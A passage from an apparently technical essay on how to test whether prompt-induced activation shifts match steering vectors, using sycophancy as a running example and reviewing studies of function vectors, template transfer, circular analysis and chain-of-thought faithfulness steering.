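The researcher averages over 100 questions. The first three parts are the same for every question, so they keep their lengths, while the noise shrinks to 6/√100 = 0.6. Squared lengths of perpendicular parts add, so the vector v has a squared length of 1 + 4 + 4 + 0.36 = 9.36. Only the parts that two such vectors share contribute to their dot product.

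If the same prompt is used on 100 new questions, the trait, generic and wording parts are all shared, so the dot product is 9 and the cosine is 9/9.36 = 0.96. If a second researcher asks for sycophancy in different words, only the trait and generic parts are shared, and the cosine is 5/9.36 = 0.53. A prompt in new words for an unrelated trait, such as formality, shares only the generic part, which gives a cosine of 4/9.36 = 0.43.

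Finally, suppose a sycophancy direction comes from text without instructions, such as a collection of flattering and frank letters. It is the sum of the trait part, with length 1, a part specific to letters, with length 2, and noise, again with length 0.6. Its squared length is 5.36 and it shares only the trait part with v, so the cosine is 1/√(9.36 × 5.36) = 0.14.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model in which prompts have no trait part at all.

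| What the researcher compares with v | Shared parts | Cosine | Cosine if no trait part exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, new questions | Trait, generic, wording | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| New wording, same trait | Trait, generic | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| New wording, another trait | Generic | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Direction from other text about the trait | Trait | 0.14 | 0 |

The highest cosine, 0.96, is the weakest evidence about the trait, because removing the trait from the model leaves it at 0.96. The cosine of 0.14 would fall to zero, so it is much better evidence that the prompt and the letters have sycophancy in common, though a reader skimming a results table would probably take it for a failure.

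The differences between the cosines are more informative than any single cosine. Using the same prompt gives a cosine 0.43 higher than using a new wording, which is the wording part's share of the squared length (4/9.36). Using the same trait gives a cosine 0.11 higher than using another trait, which is the trait part's share (1/9.36). A cosine of 0.53 for a reworded sycophancy prompt therefore means little without the cosine for a reworded formality prompt.

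The cosine also depends on how much averaging is done. The 0.96 compares two averages over 100 questions. The shift on a single new question still has all its noise, so its squared length is 9 + 36 = 45 and its cosine with v is only 9/√(45 × 9.36) = 0.44. Including that question in the 100 used to make v would raise the cosine by just 0.02, to 0.46. Leaving the question out took noise from 0.22 to zero at n = 20, but it has little effect here because the agreement comes from the wording and generic parts, which every question shares.

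Noise also limits how high a cosine can go. Mejia and colleagues measured that limit by splitting the cells for each disturbed gene into two halves and using one half to predict the other. For one gene with a weak effect, the halves hardly correlated across the full set of genes, so no model could have scored well by that measure. In the four-part example, the averages over two halves of 50 questions would have a cosine of 9/9.72 = 0.93. If the halves of a real dataset had a cosine of only 0.5, the average over the whole dataset would have a cosine of about 0.82 with its own noise-free direction, and about 0.67 with an equally noisy average that had the same noise-free direction. A cosine of 0.4 with some other direction should be judged against those limits rather than 1.

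The example is simplified, and its lengths are made up rather than measured in a particular model. Real parts won't be exactly perpendicular, because "be sycophantic" and "be agreeable" describe overlapping behavior, and a phrase like "tell them what they want to hear" contributes to both the wording part and the trait part. The noise may also be correlated across prompts that use the same questions, which would raise every cosine except perhaps the last.

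Hidden states vary more along some directions than others, and this matters most when interpreting small cosine similarities. A similarity of 0.14 is about nine times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. But if the states varied equally along only 50 directions, random pairs would typically reach 1/√50, which is also about 0.14. A better baseline for the sycophancy letters would be directions computed in the same way from letters that differ in something other than sycophancy.

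### Contrasting instructions and averaging wordings

The four-part example suggests two ways to make a vector that reflects the trait more than the prompt. One is to subtract a second instruction, such as "be honest", so that the generic part cancels. The other is to average over several wordings, so that the wording part shrinks like noise.

Suppose the researcher writes five pairs of opposing instructions and runs each pair on 20 questions, which gives 100 differences. To keep the numbers comparable, let each difference have a trait part of length 1, a wording part of length 2 and noise of length 6. Averaging over five wordings reduces the wording part to 2/√5 = 0.89, or 0.8 when squared, and averaging over 100 differences again reduces the noise to 0.6. The squared length of the averaged vector is 1 + 0.8 + 0.36 = 2.16. A second vector from five other pairs and 100 other questions shares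 only the trait part, so the cosine between the two vectors is 1/2.16 = 0.46.

This cosine is lower than the 0.53 for a single reworded prompt, but all of it comes from the trait. Without the trait part it would be zero, as would the cosine with a vector for an unrelated trait. The five original pairs on new questions would give a cosine of 1.8/2.16 = 0.83, so changing the wordings still lowers the agreement considerably. With one pair on each side the cosine would be 0.19, and with an unlimited number it would rise to 0.74, with noise keeping it from going higher.

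Both steps are necessary. If the researcher averages five wordings but subtracts the unprompted model, the generic part stays in. Two disjoint sets of sycophancy wordings then agree at 5/6.16 = 0.81, but sycophancy and formality wordings also agree at 4/6.16 = 0.65, so most of the 0.81 comes from the generic part.

The 0.46 depends on how subtracting the second instruction changes the other parts. A second prompt adds its own wording and noise, which doubles the squared length of both. If it also pushes the model away from the trait as hard as the first prompt pushes toward it, the trait part doubles in length and the cosine rises to 4/6.32 = 0.63. If the second prompt is neutral, the trait part stays at 1 and the cosine falls to 1/3.32 = 0.30. An opposite instruction is therefore the better choice, provided it does push the model away from the trait.

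The same arithmetic applies to persona vectors, which Wu and Henriksson make from five positive and five negative system prompts. Suppose the test prompt is one of the five positive ones and the researcher measures its shift from the unprompted model on new questions. Using the lengths from the 0.46 example, the vector and the shift share the trait part and a fifth of the prompt's wording part. The dot product is 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, and the cosine is 1.8/√(2.16 × 9.36) = 0.40. A prompt outside the five would score 0.22. Without any trait part, the included prompt would still score 0.26, so this partial overlap is enough to produce a higher score than a real shared trait does for a new prompt.

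Cancelling the generic part doesn't guarantee that only the trait remains. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 67 behaviors by contrasting prompts that express a behavior with prompts that suppress it, which is the kind of subtraction recommended here. They then steered three models with every vector that worked and scored all 67 behaviors each time. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. This result is about answers, so it doesn't prove that the vectors share a direction. But if sycophantic prompts tend to produce longer answers than honest ones in every wording, an "elaborate answer" part would remain after both the subtraction and the averaging, and the four-part example would include it in the trait. Pairing the test with another trait that also lengthens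 answers would help expose this.

Cosines also don't reliably predict behavior. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in how much steering one behavior changed the other. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever behavior is steered, but the effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

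### Double dipping, and where the analogy stops

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to choose what to analyze and then to analyze it. They demonstrate it with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The people judged whether the object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The analysis tested whether activity in a visual region revealed the kind of object and the task.

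The analysis first picked out voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. It then divided the scanning runs into odd and even ones, learned an average pattern for each condition from the odd runs, and used the patterns to classify the even runs. Accuracy exceeded 90% for both the object and the task, where guessing would give 50%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues got equivalent results when they ran the same procedure on randomly generated numbers.

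The error was in the first step, which had used all the runs to pick the voxels. Some voxels showed the same pattern in odd and even runs by chance, and the procedure kept those voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object was still about 75%. The circular analysis had thus exaggerated the effect of the kind of object and produced a false effect of the task.

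Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that the main claims of all 57 were wrong. They recommend choosing with one part of the data and testing with another, or using cross-validation, which rotates the parts so that each serves as the test set in turn. Leaving one question out of the mean does this with the smallest possible test set. They stress that every choice must be made again in each rotation. For steering vectors, this includes a judge's selection of answers and the choice of attention heads and layer.

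Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend running the whole analysis on random data. For steering vectors, a convenient way to do this is to flip the sign of each shift at random before averaging. This keeps the uneven spread of real hidden states but removes any direction the shifts have in common. If the flipped shifts give nearly the same cosines as the originals, the agreement is noise.

The analogy with brain imaging does not extend to what counts as independent data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues require only that the noise in the two datasets be independent. The datasets may come from the same subject and the same experiment, because a repeat scan of one person is a fair test of a claim about that person's brain. By this standard, running the sycophancy prompt on 100 new questions is a clean replication, which is correct if the claim is that this particular prompt has a consistent effect.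 But a claim about sycophancy has to hold for other prompts, and new questions remove only the noise. In the four-part example, they lower the cosine from 1 to 0.96 and leave the wording and generic parts unchanged. Flipping signs can't separate those parts from the trait either, because it destroys all three.

A closer parallel is pseudoreplication, in which an analysis treats repeated measurements of the same subject as independent. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010), Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Similarly, asking a hundred questions under one system prompt measures one wording a hundred times. For a claim about the trait, the sample size is one, and error bars computed from the hundred questions will be far too narrow.

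Rubinov's *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) describes a form of circularity that new data would not fix, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimates that it has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. He advises building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing whether the proposed discovery goes beyond it. For prompts, it is already known that any instruction shifts the hidden states and that its phrasing matters. The benchmark is therefore the agreement measured for an unrelated trait, using the same template, number of wordings and choice of layer. Only agreement above that benchmark counts as evidence specific to sycophancy.

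Held-out wordings also become a weaker test the more they are reused. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that researchers usually consult a held-out set more than once, and that each choice they make after looking at it fits the result more closely to that set. They cite a simulation in which David Freedman picked the variables that seemed to predict an outcome, fitted a model to the same data, and found "significant" relationships where none existed. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the one where five held-out prompts agree best with the vector has made a milder version of this mistake. Dwork and colleagues offer an algorithm that limits how much each look at the held-out data reveals. Prompts take little effort to write, so it is easier to choose the layer using one set of held-out wordings and report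 the cosine for another.

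## Holding out wordings, questions and templates

A persona vector usually comes from five opposing pairs of instructions and 20 questions. That gives 100 differences but only five wordings of the instructions, and a claim about the trait depends on those five. Suppose a researcher averages the 20 differences for each pair, and the five resulting vectors are perpendicular and about equally long. The vectors have nothing in common, but each still has a cosine of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with the mean of all five. A reader who took the sample size to be 100 would expect 1/√100, or 0.10, and would mistake the 0.45 for a real effect.

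If the averages contain little noise, the cosine stays near 0.45 on a benchmark with 20 new questions and the same five pairs of instructions, because both sides still share the wording component. The cosine falls to zero only with a new pair of instructions.

Researchers who have saved their activations can check for this without running the model again. They compute the vector from four of the five pairs, compare it with the fifth, and repeat until each pair has been left out once. In the example, this lowers the cosine from 0.45 to zero. To also remove the effect of the writer's habits, they need new instructions written by a different person or model.

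### Setting up the comparison

For the sycophancy example, with formality as the unrelated trait, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Write five opposing pairs of sycophancy instructions for making the vector. Ask someone who hasn't seen them to write five more for testing. The test pairs should avoid the key words of the original ones and vary in form: a rule ("Never contradict the user"), a description ("You hate to disappoint people"), or a situation ("If the user shares a poem, praise it").
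2. Divide the questions at random into two halves. Use one half only with the extraction instructions and the other only with the test instructions.
3. Give each half its own baseline. If the baseline is the unprompted model, splitting the questions already does this. If it is a neutral or opposing instruction, write different ones for the two halves.
4. Choose the layer, the token position and any filter on the answers using the extraction half alone. A good way to choose the layer is to see where the vector steers best on spare questions, since this doesn't involve the cosine at all.
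5. Write formality instructions in the same way and in the same number, and test them with the same questions, template and layer.
6. Measure the cosines in the original template, then repeat the test in another one, for example with the instruction in the user's turn instead of the system prompt. Read the hidden state at a token with the same role in both.

The template changes last because a researcher who changes the wording and the template together can't tell which of them lowered the cosine.

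This design gives ten cosines with the sycophancy vector, five from sycophancy pairs and five from formality pairs. A paper should report all ten so that readers can see how few wordings there are. If the trait made no difference, the chance of all five sycophancy pairs ranking above all five formality pairs would be 1 in 252. With three pairs per trait, it would be 1 in 20, however many questions the researcher asks.

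If the sycophancy pairs rank clearly higher, two independently written sets of instructions share an effect that formality instructions lack. The construction could not have guaranteed that result. The shared effect may still be something like warmer or longer answers, so adding a second control trait likely to produce it too, such as friendliness, would make the result more specific.

A low cosine is harder to interpret. The layer may be a poor choice, or the averages may be too noisy, which splitting each set of questions in half would reveal. Even if the low cosine is well measured, the two vectors may still change the model's answers in the same way. None of the published studies I describe here follows all six steps, but several follow some of them.

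### Steering under changed prompts

Most early work tested steering vectors only under the prompts they came from. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues computed CAA vectors for 40 datasets and then changed the prompt. For a dataset about whether the model thinks people are watching it, they added the sentence "You believe you are not being watched by humans", or its opposite, to the system prompt or the user's message. In some tests, they made the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behavior, then tested it with a user message that discouraged the behavior.

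Tan and colleagues measured steering by fitting a line to the model's preference for the matching answer at seven steering strengths and taking its slope. Datasets on which steering worked well under the original prompt tended to be those on which it worked well under the changed one, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Steering was weaker on average after the change. They also chose the layer on a separate validation split and kept it for every dataset, as recommended in step 4.

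However, the study used only one encouraging and one discouraging sentence per trait, so it covers many traits but can't show how much a result depends on the phrasing. It also tests whether a vector still works when a prompt is present, rather than whether the prompt itself pushes the model along the vector.

Their comparison of vectors made under different prompts is more relevant to that question. The more two prompts differed in how they made the unsteered model behave, the lower the cosine between their vectors tended to be (rank correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen). So a prompt that changes behavior a lot may also change the direction that the same questions produce.

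### The same questions in seven formats

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports a test of how far the format of the prompt affects the vector. For each of its 36 multiple-choice datasets, the researchers made seven vectors from the same 250 questions. A prompt could contain an answer already filled in, an instruction, five demonstrations, or any combination of these. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86:

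| Formats compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Both have the answer filled in, plus an instruction, demonstrations or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Both have the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Neither has the answer filled in | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All pairs of formats | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Sampling noise can't explain this spread, because with 200 to 500 questions, vectors made repeatedly in the same format have cosines above 0.99 with one another. But the lowest values come from pairs in which only one format has the answer filled in, and these pairs also differ in token position. One hidden state comes from the answer itself and the other from just before it, before the model has produced an answer. The 0.07 therefore overstates the effect of changing the prompt alone.

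The third row, which is more surprising, includes a comparison between an instruction alone and the same instruction followed by five demonstrations. The two vectors share the instruction text, the questions and the token position, yet their cosine is at most 0.44. Sharing these elements makes agreement likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the model's response to an instruction depends on what else is in the context.

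The vectors pointed in different directions but had similar effects on average. Each format's vector increased the model's preference for the matching answer across 500 test questions per dataset, and no format was clearly the best. But steering moved 29% to 43% of answers the wrong way, depending on the format.

The vectors also differ in ways the averages don't show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the longer thesis on the same experiments, compares their success dataset by dataset and question by question. Many pairs of formats had correlations above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. So two vectors can have the same average effect while helping on different questions. All the tests used the plain format with no instruction or demonstrations, which may have favored the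 vector made in that format.

This experiment varied the format but not the wording, because each dataset had only one pair of opposing instructions. Repeating those instructions made the vectors settle quickly. When the prompts had an instruction and no answer filled in, a vector made from just 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most datasets. The full vector still steered no better than those from the other formats. Across datasets, closer agreement among the differences predicts better steering, but adding an instruction raised the agreement without improving the steering. This is what one would expect if much of the added agreement came from repeating the same words.

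### Transfer between templates

Nadaf varied the phrasing of the task, using eight templates for each of 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or plural. The antonym templates included "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". A vector from one template can be tested on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs of templates per task and 4,032 over all 12 tasks and six models. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

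Vectors that worked in their own template mostly worked in the others too. These are results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Accuracy in the vector's own template | Accuracy in other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plural | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Vectors that failed in other templates had usually been weak in their own. The correlation between accuracy in a vector's own template and accuracy in other templates was 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. Transfer between styles, for instance from a sentence to function notation, was as good as transfer within one style.

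Two features of the design may make transfer look somewhat easier than it is. Nadaf reports the best accuracy from a search over layers and steering strengths, which raises all the figures and could hide some of the loss between templates. The templates also share key words. For example, all eight antonym templates contain either "antonym" or "opposite". Good transfer between them is therefore stronger evidence against dependence on sentence structure than against dependence on vocabulary.

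The cosine between two templates' vectors was a poor guide to transfer. The task a pair belonged to explained 40% to 58% of the variance in accuracy by itself, and adding the cosine raised that share by at most 1.1 percentage points. One exception was naming the colors of objects in Mistral's instruction-tuned model, where cosine and accuracy had a correlation of 0.59. A researcher who tested only a task like this could wrongly expect a strong relationship in the others.

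### A correlation that came from pooling tasks

An earlier post by Nadaf, which moderators of the online forum LessWrong rejected, reported a much more dramatic result on three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B: antonyms, capitalization and reversing the sentiment of a sentence. Across 2,688 comparisons in the base model, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572. Taken literally, the more alike two vectors were, the worse one tended to do in the other's template.

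Within individual tasks, the correlation nearly disappeared or changed sign. It was −0.15 for antonyms, −0.10 for capitalization and +0.25 for sentiment. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group.

The explanation is that only the antonym vectors worked. Even in their own templates, they had an average accuracy of 57%, compared with 0% for capitalization and 2% for sentiment. The vectors for the two failing tasks also happened to be more alike, so on a scatter plot those tasks form a cluster with high cosines and almost no accuracy, while antonyms form one with lower cosines and moderate accuracy. A line through both clusters slopes downward, although neither cluster has that slope. Of the 438 pairs with a cosine above 0.80 and an accuracy below 40%, 428 came from the failing tasks.

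Nadaf suggests that the failing vectors were alike because they had captured the templates' shared formatting instead of the task. That is plausible. Similarly, in the larger study, the vectors for spelling a word backwards were more alike across the eight templates than those for any other task, even though they seldom worked.

The post's explanation of why capitalization failed has held up less well. It proposed that changing individual characters might not correspond to a single direction in the model. In the larger study, which used new templates, capitalization vectors averaged 41% accuracy on the same base model, ranging from 0% to 90% depending on the template. The templates therefore probably caused at least part of the earlier failure.

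The same mistake is easy to make when comparing prompts with steering vectors. If a researcher pools 20 traits and half of the vectors don't steer, a correlation between cosine and behavior may only reflect the difference between the vectors that steer and those that don't. It is safer to test each vector's effect before calculating any cosines, and to report the correlation within each trait.

### Different cues and different datasets

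A comparison can also hold out the situation in which a behavior occurs. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit to using a hint. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, an answer hidden in metadata, a way to fool the grader, or an unethical insider tip. To make each vector, they averaged activations over answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint and subtracted the average over answers whose reasoning didn't. The prompts for both sets contained the hint, so the subtraction did not compare prompts with and without it.

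In Gemma-3 12B, the largest model, the vectors for the professor, metadata and insider cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the grader vector had slightly negative cosines with all three. This could mean that admitting to a grading trick is a different behavior, but the vectors also came from different layers, the grader vector from layer 7 and the others from layers 12, 15 and 41. Nguyen and colleagues chose each layer by how well a classifier predicted mentions of the cue on the test data, and the classifiers for these cues were only modestly better than chance.

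They also made vectors from templated answers that either mentioned or ignored the cue, and compared these at a common layer. The average cosine between vectors for different cues rose to 0.88. For the grader and metadata cues, it rose from −0.20 with the original vectors to 0.94. Part of the increase may come from using one layer, and part from sentence patterns that the templated answers share. One could separate these effects by comparing the original vectors at a common layer, or by having different people write the answers for each cue.

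The comparison across datasets shows most clearly that vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect. The researchers used the professor cue to make separate vectors from GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). In Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78, while the BBH vector, from layer 3, had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector. Steering with the BBH vector still made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU questions.

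A vector's effect depended more on where the researchers applied it than on where it came from. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect in a new dataset correlated at 0.97 with the effect of that dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect in its original dataset. For cues, the two correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. A shared baseline raises the higher correlation in each pair, since both effects are measured by subtracting the same unsteered answers. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this and measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions. The higher correlations then fell to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for cues, partly because the smaller samples were noisier.

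A low cosine between a held-out prompt's shift and a steering vector therefore isn't enough to conclude that the two work differently. In the BBH case, the cosine was only 0.04, but steering the model showed that the vector still had the intended effect.

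## Using a direction from a different source

New wordings and templates remove the words that a vector and a prompt share, but both may still contain the effect that any instruction has. In the four-part example, this shared effect made a sycophancy instruction match a formality instruction almost as well as it matched a reworded sycophancy instruction. Only the direction computed from flattering and frank letters could match the prompt because of sycophancy alone.

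Several methods can give a more independent direction for a real model. Demonstrations still put the behavior into the context, but they show it instead of asking for it. Contrasting texts, fine-tuning and gradient descent can leave the context unchanged. The table shows each method applied to the prompt "be sycophantic", with the more independent sources toward the bottom.

| Source of the direction | How to make it for sycophancy | What it may still share with the prompt |
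|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Put a few chats with flattering answers before the question | The template, the questions, and the effect of having any task in the context |
| Another format or language | Give the demonstrations in French or as multiple-choice questions | The effect of having any task in the context |
| New examples (when the prompt under test also consists of demonstrations) | Use chats with no question or answer in common | The layout, and similar words |
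| Contrasting texts | Subtract frank letters from flattering ones | The tone and length of flattering text |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy on flattering answers and subtract the original model's hidden states on the same prompts | The prompt itself, if it produced the training answers |
| Gradient descent | Adjust the vector until the model predicts flattering answers | The prompt itself, if it produced the target answers |

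### Demonstrations and instructions

A model can name the capital of Egypt after reading either the examples "Japan, Tokyo" and "Chile, Santiago" or the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". The two prompts share only the final query. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether examples and instructions also produce the same task direction inside the model.

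To do this, they extended function vectors from demonstrations to instructions. The original method finds the important attention heads by shuffling the labels in the demonstrations and checking which heads can restore the right answer. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues swapped it for text of similar length and probability that says nothing about the task. They used three kinds of replacement, shown here for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term":

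- tokens sampled from the model itself, such as "cabbage(path_info ==="
- fragments of Wikipedia articles, such as "Based in Toledo"
- instructions for other tasks, such as "Provide the plural version"

A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the real instructions from demonstrations of each task, producing up to 200 short and 200 longer ones. For each model and task, Davidson and colleagues kept the five that gave the highest accuracy and averaged each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts. They then measured each head's effect as in the original method, but with the uninformative prompts in place of the shuffled ones. The instruction function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks, both lengths and all three replacements.

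Davidson and colleagues don't subtract the activations produced by the uninformative prompts, so an instruction function vector still includes whatever these heads produce for any instruction. The instruction and demonstration vectors also come from prompts with the same question-and-answer layout and are taken at the same token position, and the person who wrote the instructions had seen demonstrations. All of this makes the two kinds of vector more likely to match.

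Both kinds of vector worked. When the prompt contained only a query, with no instruction or demonstrations, adding the instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. It worked poorly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, at least at the fixed layer the study used for its main results. The demonstration vectors, which were tested on prompts with shuffled labels, performed even better.

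However, the vectors came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven in common in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share on average about 0.6 heads in the smaller model, which has 672, and 0.4 in the larger one, which has 1,024. The overlap is small, but at least ten times what chance would give. Noise in the ranking probably doesn't explain the small overlap, because the top heads were much the same for short and long instructions and for all three replacements.

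Davidson and colleagues directly compared the average outputs of the shared heads. The outputs for short and long instructions had a higher cosine similarity with each other than either had with the outputs for demonstrations. The similarity between instructions and demonstrations rose in later layers, and was no higher in instruction-tuned models than in base ones. These are raw outputs at the same token of the same layout, so a head that does much the same thing before every answer would give a high cosine similarity even for two unrelated tasks. Comparing the outputs for antonym instructions with those for plural demonstrations would show how much of the similarity is specific to the task.

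Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either one, except in the base Llama-3.1-8B. This could mean that the vectors carry different information, or only that stronger steering works better. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and for some models and tests this did about as well as adding the two different vectors. The control isn't perfectly matched, because adding a vector to itself doubles its length, while adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length multiplies the length by only 1.41. Scaling one vector to the length of the sum would be a fairer comparison. Combining different vectors had a clearer advantage when the researchers used the best layer for each model, so some of the benefit may come from different information.

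Davidson and colleagues also built crossed vectors by choosing the heads that mattered for one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs on the other kind. Every crossed vector did worse than the ordinary ones. Instruction heads with demonstration outputs usually did better than demonstration heads with instruction outputs, except in base models tested on shuffled demonstrations. They conclude that following instructions relies on heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

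They support this with the effects of single heads. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in the probability of the right answer when one head's output is replaced.

| Model | Demonstrations, own heads | Demonstrations, instruction heads | Instructions, own heads | Instructions, demonstration heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
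| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Instruction heads help more with demonstrations, in absolute terms, than demonstration heads help with instructions, but the best heads for demonstrations also have much larger effects than the best heads for instructions. Relative to the heads chosen for each kind of prompt, the asymmetry reverses. Instruction heads achieve 16% to 25% of the effect that demonstration heads have on demonstrations, while demonstration heads achieve 28% to 50% of the effect that instruction heads have on instructions. The crossed vectors still differ in accuracy, but this may just mean that demonstrations produce a stronger task signal in whichever heads one reads.

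Another of their results suggests that instruction vectors capture something that exists before a model learns to follow instructions. Vectors from instruction-tuned models steered several base models nearly as well as they steered the models they came from, although the base versions of Llama-3.2 gained little or nothing.

A demonstration vector is therefore a reasonable choice for testing an instruction, because its construction doesn't guarantee agreement with the instruction's effect, and the shared heads make some agreement plausible. But a low cosine similarity would be hard to interpret, since Davidson and colleagues note that a different method might find a common representation where function vectors don't.

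### Other formats and languages

Demonstrations of the same task can also differ in their answer format or language. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models demonstrations of seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. Each concept came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each concept in each format, or 1,050 in total.

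The researchers chose one set of attention heads by its effect on answers across all the formats, then summed those heads' outputs for each prompt. Using the same heads for every format should make the resulting vectors more similar. Yet function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, regardless of concept.

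This is the four-part example in a real model. If a researcher made an antonym vector from open-ended demonstrations and compared it with new open-ended antonym prompts, a cosine of 0.90 would not be strong evidence of an antonym direction. Plural prompts would give about the same figure, because the format contributes far more to it than the task does.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that respond to the concept regardless of format. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same concept had higher cosines than other pairs. They summed the outputs of the best heads and called the result a concept vector. Concept vectors group by concept partly because the heads were selected for doing so. But the selection did not guarantee that these heads would differ from the ones that drive the answers. The top-20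 lists for the two kinds of head had no heads in common in Llama 3.1 70B, one in Llama 3.1 8B, one in Qwen2.5-72B and four in Qwen2.5-7B.

The result of a steering test was also not guaranteed in advance. The researchers wrote prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation, then steered toward antonyms. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without steering gave the start of a French translation a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which got only 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

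| Prompts used to make the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple-choice | Opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with an opening bracket. So the function vectors encoded the format of their prompts as well as the concept, and the low cosines between them reflected a real difference in their effects.

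Concept vectors seem better for a test that should not depend on format. However, they worked when the prompt already contained some antonyms but had almost no effect when it contained no examples. A high cosine between a prompt's shift and a concept vector would therefore be good evidence that the prompt makes the model represent the concept, but weaker evidence that this representation produces the answer.

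For sycophancy, it helps to make the vector from one format and compare it with prompts in another, with a control trait such as formality in both. If a sycophancy vector made from multiple-choice questions matches the effects of open-ended sycophancy prompts better than those of open-ended formality prompts, format can't explain the difference.

### Examples with no words in common

When the prompt under test is a set of demonstrations, the simplest independent source for the direction is another set with different content. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, did this with lists of four words from one category, such as sports. They drew the categories from a dataset of 117 for which people had supplied examples, and tested five base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

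For each list, they took the hidden state of the last word after the other three and subtracted its hidden state when it stood alone. This is the prompt-induced shift δ(p, x), with the first three words as p and the last word as x. They then subtracted the average shift over many lists from many categories:

d′ = δ(p, x) − mean δ

The second subtraction removes the effect that any list of words would have, much as averaging over unrelated instructions removes the generic instruction component. Without this subtraction, lists of sports and lists of vegetables would look alike just because both are lists.

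In all five models, shifts from two lists of the same category had higher cosines than shifts from lists of different categories, even when the lists had no words in common. Shared words can't have produced the difference, and neither can the list layout, which was the same for every category.

When Lepori and colleagues shuffled the words of a single list, the new shift had an average cosine of at most about 0.6 with the original. A list with entirely different words is unlikely to have a higher cosine, so 0.4 would be two-thirds of the realistic maximum.

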